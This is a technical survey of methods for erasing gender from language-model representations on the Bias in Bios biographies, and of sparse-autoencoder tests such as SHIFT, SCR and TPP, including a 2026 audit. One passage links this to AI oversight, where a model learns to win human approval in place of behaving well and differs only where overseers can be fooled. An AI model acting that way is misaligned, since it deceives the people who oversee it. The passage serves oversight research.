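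Linear erasure has a version of the same problem. Guardedness is a property of the whole dataset, and Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier might still recover gender among the nurses alone. In the example, suppose that female and male nurses had the same mean vector, N, and female and male surgeons the same mean, S. The women's overall mean would be 0.9N + 0.1S and the men's 0.1N + 0.9S. LEACE makes the overall means equal, which would require N = S. So if the nurses' mean still differs from the surgeons' after the erasure, women's and men's means must differ within at least one occupation, and TPR gaps compare women and men within occupations.

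LEACE guarantees a kind of parity, but only for the average scores of linear classifiers. A final decision depends on which score is highest, or on whether a score passes a threshold. If nine in ten women score +1 for "nurse" and the tenth scores −9, while nine in ten men score −1 and the tenth scores +9, both averages are zero. A classifier that labels everyone with a score above zero a nurse still selects 90% of the women and 10% of the men. The same threshold would predict gender with 90% accuracy, because LEACE defines guardedness by convex training losses, not accuracy. On BERT this made no visible difference, and the accuracy of logistic regression in predicting gender fell to chance.

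To address differences within occupations, Ravfogel and colleagues train INLP's gender classifier in each round on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, which makes the representations of women and men more similar within each occupation. They used this variant for all their results on the biographies, and it probably helps to explain why their gap fell by 48%, compared with 25% for RLACE and 20% for LEACE after refitting. The methods also differ in how much other information they remove, and none of these papers separates the two effects. With this variant, gender may remain predictable from occupation across the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues note that being oblivious to gender does not in general satisfy other definitions of fairness, although obliviousness and fairness by those definitions tended to go together in their experiments.

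### Recovering gender with nonlinear classifiers

A linear method prevents only linear classifiers from recovering gender. After 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, a linear classifier could no longer distinguish male-associated words from female-associated ones, but a small neural network still did so with 85% accuracy. After RLACE, the accuracy of such networks was above 90%. Ravfogel's teams therefore advise passing the resulting vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

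Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form. Several groups have still tried, using methods that aim to make the whole distribution of vectors, not only its mean, the same for women and men.

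LEOPARD, introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), does this with a projection. It measures the similarity of two vectors by exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. The two distributions match if women's vectors are on average as similar to men's as the vectors within each group are to one another. LEOPARD adjusts the projection to bring the distributions closer to matching, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The version in the table applies a form of LEACE first. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods, which Saillenfest and Lemberger reimplemented.

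| Method | Gender accuracy of a nonlinear probe | Occupation accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | about 80% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |

LEOPARD with 50 dimensions hides gender almost perfectly but lowers occupation accuracy by 26 points. With 150 dimensions, the gender probe's accuracy is 55.9% and occupation accuracy is 65.5%.

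Some of the reduction in the table's gaps may come from recognising fewer people's occupations, since a classifier that answered "professor" for everyone would have an RMS gap of zero and be right about 30% of the time. At 350 dimensions, LEOPARD keeps 72.7% accuracy with a gap of 0.104. RLACE reached 0.109 while losing almost no accuracy, though from a lower starting point and with a linear occupation classifier. If only the size of the gap matters, nonlinear erasure seems not worth the lost accuracy. But it also changes the pattern of the gaps. With 250 dimensions, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13, so the remaining errors no longer fell mainly on whichever gender was the minority.

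Akbari and colleagues argue that the earlier methods do not remove all gender information. They used several nonlinear probes to predict gender from the erased vectors and recorded the most successful one. After erasure with the best earlier method they tested, the probe still predicted gender 8 points above chance on frozen BERT and 14 points above chance on a BERT model trained for occupation prediction. The comparison did not include LEOPARD.

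Their own method, Obliviator, works in rounds. Each round trains a small network to transform the vectors so that they depend as little as possible on gender, by a general measure of statistical dependence, but still depend strongly on the original vectors. It then selects features of the transformed vectors that are uncorrelated with gender but still informative about the originals, and passes them to the next round. If occupation labels are available, Obliviator can use them to protect information about occupation. On the biographies, it reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about chance. Occupation accuracy fell substantially with frozen BERT and no occupation labels, but only slightly with the labels and vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a much larger model.

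Akbari and colleagues infer that erasing gender conflicts with predicting occupation because of what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily because of a link in the real world. This is partly right, but the dataset also imposes a limit. By Jourdan's count, guessing gender from a person's true occupation is right 62% of the time. If predicted occupations contained no information about gender, guessing from them could do no better than always answering "male", which is right 54% of the time. The two guesses can differ only where the predicted occupation is wrong, so at least 8% of the predictions would have to be wrong. Complete erasure therefore limits occupation accuracy to about 92% on this dataset. The BERT classifiers in these experiments reach 80% to 85%, so a method could still erase gender with little loss of accuracy, but a classifier above 92% would have to become less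 accurate, whichever model produced its vectors.

The newest method, from October 2026, is simpler to train. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns each vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder network tries to rebuild x from z and the gender label. Because the decoder is given gender separately, z only has to contain the other information required to rebuild x. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between z and gender. The method uses no occupation labels, but on BERT vectors of the biographies it retained more occupation accuracy for a given level of erasure than its competitors, including the version of Obliviator that does use them.

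It also comes with a theorem that z keeps as much information about x as any gender-independent representation computed from x can, provided the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of gender. The theorem assumes that everything in x apart from gender is statistically independent of gender. This is false for these biographies because x also contains information about occupation, which is correlated with gender. Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised, and in a simulation they found that small violations did little harm. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will achieve perfect reconstruction and independence from gender. The decoder can also be used for what they call steering. Given the z of a woman's biography and the label "male", it estimates the vector that the biography would have had if its subject were a man.

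## Testing whether a classifier can be made to ignore gender

INLP, LEACE and the other erasure methods need gender labels, and they need biographies in which gender and occupation do not always coincide. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Bias in Bios to build a task in which neither is available for training. They trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender and occupation predicted the label equally well. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier is meant to use occupation, so gender is a *spurious feature*, a property that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier is not meant to use. Erasing gender with labels from this training set would erase occupation too, because the two sets of labels are identical.

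Marks and colleagues connect the task to a worry about overseeing AI. Developers train language models on human feedback, often on problems people can check, and then use them on harder problems people cannot check. On the easy problems, the answers people approve of are mostly the good ones, so a model that had learned to win approval would earn the same reward as one that had learned to behave well. The two models would behave differently only where the overseer can be fooled. More examples of the same kind would not help, just as more biographies of male professors and female nurses would not.

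### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

The classifier in this experiment is linear. It uses the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

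x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error.

Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, has a fixed direction vᵢ, and fᵢ is how active it is on a particular token. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sizes of the fᵢ, so that only a few latents are active at once. This is meant to make each latent represent something a person can recognise. Marks and colleagues trained these autoencoders at many points in Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many latents as the vector has components. Machine-learning researchers rated the latents that mattered most to the biography classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons.

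The method for correcting the classifier, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the latents that drive the classifier. A latent's effect is the change in the classifier's loss, −log(probability of the true label), when the latent goes to zero. An exact answer would take a separate run of the model for every latent, so SHIFT estimates the effects from gradients. On this task 67 latents passed the threshold.
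2. Have a person judge each latent. The researchers looked at the passages of general web text that activated it most, and at the tokens whose probability changed most without it. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it as irrelevant. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In all they judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
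3. *Ablate* the irrelevant latents, which here means setting them to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses with those latents still switched off.

The table gives the results on the balanced test set. For gender accuracy, each prediction of "nurse" counts as a guess that the person is a woman, so 50% is ideal. The last column is the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

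| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

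These figures also show where the errors fell. Let c be the occupation accuracy for male professors and female nurses, and d the accuracy for female professors and male nurses. Occupation accuracy is then (c + d)/2. Gender accuracy is (c + 1 − d)/2, because a wrong occupation prediction for the second pair of groups matches the person's gender. Solving for the original classifier gives c = 99.3% and d = 24.5%, so it followed gender about three times out of four when gender and occupation pointed to different answers. SHIFT raised d to 84.5% and lowered c to 92.5%. Retraining then raised d to 91.1% and c to 95.1%. The training set still rewards using gender, so retraining could have made the classifier rely on it again. It did not, which suggests that the ablation had removed most of the gender information the classifier could use.

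The concept bottleneck lets the classifier use only a text's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". Writing that list requires knowing the relevant vocabulary in advance. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used gender labels to pick the neurons, ablating them worked much worse than ablating latents. Ablating the latents a person chose matched the occupation accuracy of ablating latents chosen with gender labels, and did better on the worst group.

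SHIFT needed no labelled examples that separate gender from occupation, and no further biographies. It did need trained autoencoders and a person who could recognise gender in a latent and knew that it was irrelevant to the job. This is a real achievement, but the test favoured the method, because the researchers had designed it around gender and already knew which spurious feature to look for. Many of the latents detected gendered pronouns and names. Scrubbing would have deleted these from the text without an autoencoder, but it is not among the baselines. A model's sensitivity to approval may be much harder to spot, because no list of words marks it and a latent for "a reviewer would like this" could look very much like a latent for "this is correct".

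### Later results on the professor and nurse task

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) got a slightly better result on Pythia-70M with one autoencoder than with the 16 in the original set-up. Their classifier's occupation accuracy rose from 59% to 88% with the original set-up and to 90% with the single autoencoder. The single autoencoder was a newer type, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents.

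*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) applied the task to larger models. Its method, CircuitLasso, replaces SHIFT's first step with a linear regression that predicts the label from the latents at one layer. The regression includes a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and CircuitLasso ranks the latents by the size of their coefficients. A person still picks out the ones related to gender. On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso reached 90.5% occupation accuracy, and 94.2% after retraining. The table shows occupation accuracy on two of Google's Gemma models, with accuracy for the worst group in brackets.

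| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% (4.1%) | 70.8% (23.4%) |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% (86.8%) | 94.7% (91.5%) |
| SHIFT | 72.8% (43.7%) | 77.1% (67.9%) |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2% (92.4%) | 96.0% (90.3%) |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% (50.5%) | 81.5% (69.8%) |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1% (92.9%) | 96.9% (91.5%) |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% (91.7%) | 95.7% (90.5%) |

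Most of the improvement came from the ablation on Pythia-70M, but from retraining on the Gemma models. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT's ablation reduced gender accuracy to 51.6% but raised occupation accuracy by only three points, so removing the gender latents must also have disrupted what the old classifier used to recognise occupation. The keyword baseline, which uses no autoencoder, comes within about two points of the best method on Gemma-2-9B and ties with it on the worst group. For these two occupations, at least, using a short list of words works nearly as well as inspecting latents.

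Yin and colleagues present speed as their main contribution. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908 seconds, but neither figure includes the time a person spends judging the latents. At a minute each, judging the 59 latents that CircuitLasso selected would take about an hour, so saving 13 minutes of computing matters less than it seems.

### Turning the task into a score

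SHIFT depends on a person's judgement, which makes it too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for autoencoders, automated it as *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR). The biased classifier is the same kind as before. To choose the latents, SCR trains a second probe to predict gender. The 2024 paper gives the formula for a latent's score:

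(v · w) × (mean activation for one gender − mean activation for the other),

where v is the latent's direction and w the gender probe's weights. A latent scores highly if it pushes the probe towards one gender and is also more active for that gender. SCR ablates the latents with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, and computes

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased).

Each A is occupation accuracy on the balanced set, measured for the biased classifier after ablation, the same classifier before ablation, or an ideal probe trained directly on occupation. As an invented example, suppose the biased classifier scores 60% before ablation and 81% after, and the ideal probe scores 95%. Ablation gained 21 of a possible 35 points, so SCR is 0.6. If ablation had damaged the classifier and lowered its accuracy to 53%, SCR would be −0.2.

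Choosing latents with a gender probe requires gender labels, which SHIFT did not need. That is reasonable for testing whether a few of an autoencoder's latents contain all the gender information and little else, but a high SCR is no evidence that a person could have found those latents unaided. The 2024 version also tried using a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge which latents to keep. Its agreement with human labels was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for occupation). Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench left it out.

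SCR uses four pairs of occupations from the biographies: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. It also uses four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the spurious feature is whether the review is positive.

*Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP), the companion score, does not involve gender. It uses a separate probe for each of five occupations (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and each of five Amazon categories. The test ablates the latents most important to one probe and measures how far every probe's accuracy falls. TPP is the average fall for the targeted probe minus the average fall for the others. If ablating the dentist latents lowered the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and each other probe's by 2 (again invented numbers), dentists would contribute 0.18. The published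 formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make this negative, but that must be a slip, since the paper treats high scores as good.

### How biased the biased classifier is

SCR can only measure the removal of a bias that the classifier has. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that whether a classifier picks up gender bias depends on how it is trained. With a large batch size, where each weight update averages over many biographies, a probe on Gemma-2-2B scored below 55% on gender and had almost no bias to remove. With smaller batches, the probe used both profession and gender. SAEBench uses batches of 16.

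How much a probe relies on gender also depends on the model. Probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while those on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on occupation. For professors and nurses, the Gemma probe scored 86% on occupation and 64% on gender before any ablation. The researchers therefore reversed the test on Gemma, ablating occupation latents to improve gender classification, which rose to 83%. For the same model and occupations, Yin and colleagues report a probe that started out more accurate on gender (79.5%) than on occupation (69.6%). The amount of bias therefore depends partly on training settings, and two SCR figures are comparable only if those settings match.

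### The 2026 audit

In May 2026, one of SAEBench's co-authors published an audit of its scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate autoencoders.

For evidence from real data, Chanin trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. With 10 latents ablated, SCR fell for two of the four, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Typical scores at this setting are between 0.1 and 0.3, so the larger decline is substantial. TPP rose during training when the test ablated 10 latents or fewer, and fell for all four autoencoders when it ablated 50 or more.

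The declines do not show that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one, as Chanin takes them to imply. The slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, where the earlier papers had found most of the improvement. In a separate check, an autoencoder with random weights scored about zero on SCR, against 0.208 for a properly trained one. SCR could also decline without the autoencoder getting worse, because of feature splitting. An autoencoder can get better at reconstructing activations while dividing gender among more and narrower latents, which Karvonen and colleagues suspected when larger dictionaries scored worse. Ablating 10 latents would then remove less of the gender information, and a lower SCR would be correct. Real data cannot settle this, because nobody knows which directions a language model uses.

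For that reason Chanin also used synthetic activations, made by adding known directions from a set of 16,384. Chanin could then measure an autoencoder's quality by pairing its latents with the true directions and averaging how closely they align. Across 35 trained autoencoders, the rank correlation between SCR and this measure depended heavily on how many latents the test ablated.

| Latents ablated | Correlation of SCR with true quality |
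|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

Even with 10 latents, a perfect autoencoder built from the true directions ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR. At the same setting, TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality.

Ablating a fixed number of latents probably explains much of this. In a perfect autoencoder, the spurious feature occupies one or two latents, so a test that ablates 10 also deletes eight or nine others, some of which the classifier needs. A worse autoencoder that spreads the feature over 10 latents loses less. Ablating 500 latents removes about an eighth of the 4,096 in the synthetic autoencoders, but less than 1% of the 65,000 in SAEBench's. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their comparisons broke down at 500 and based their main results on 20, where Chanin's correlation was still positive. The negative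 correlation at 50 is harder to excuse, because they had described results from 5 to 50 as similar.

SCR can still distinguish very different designs, but not similar ones. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each, a different variant scored highest on SCR with 10 latents for each starting point.

None of the synthetic activations came from a biography, so the perfect autoencoder's poor rank comes from a fault in the scoring rule that would arise with any dataset. The audit gives no reason to doubt the occupation or gender labels. The declines during training appear in results averaged across the biographies and the Amazon reviews, so they cannot be attributed to either dataset. The audit also does not undermine the original professor and nurse experiment, which reports the classifier's accuracy directly and lets a person decide how many latents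 to remove.
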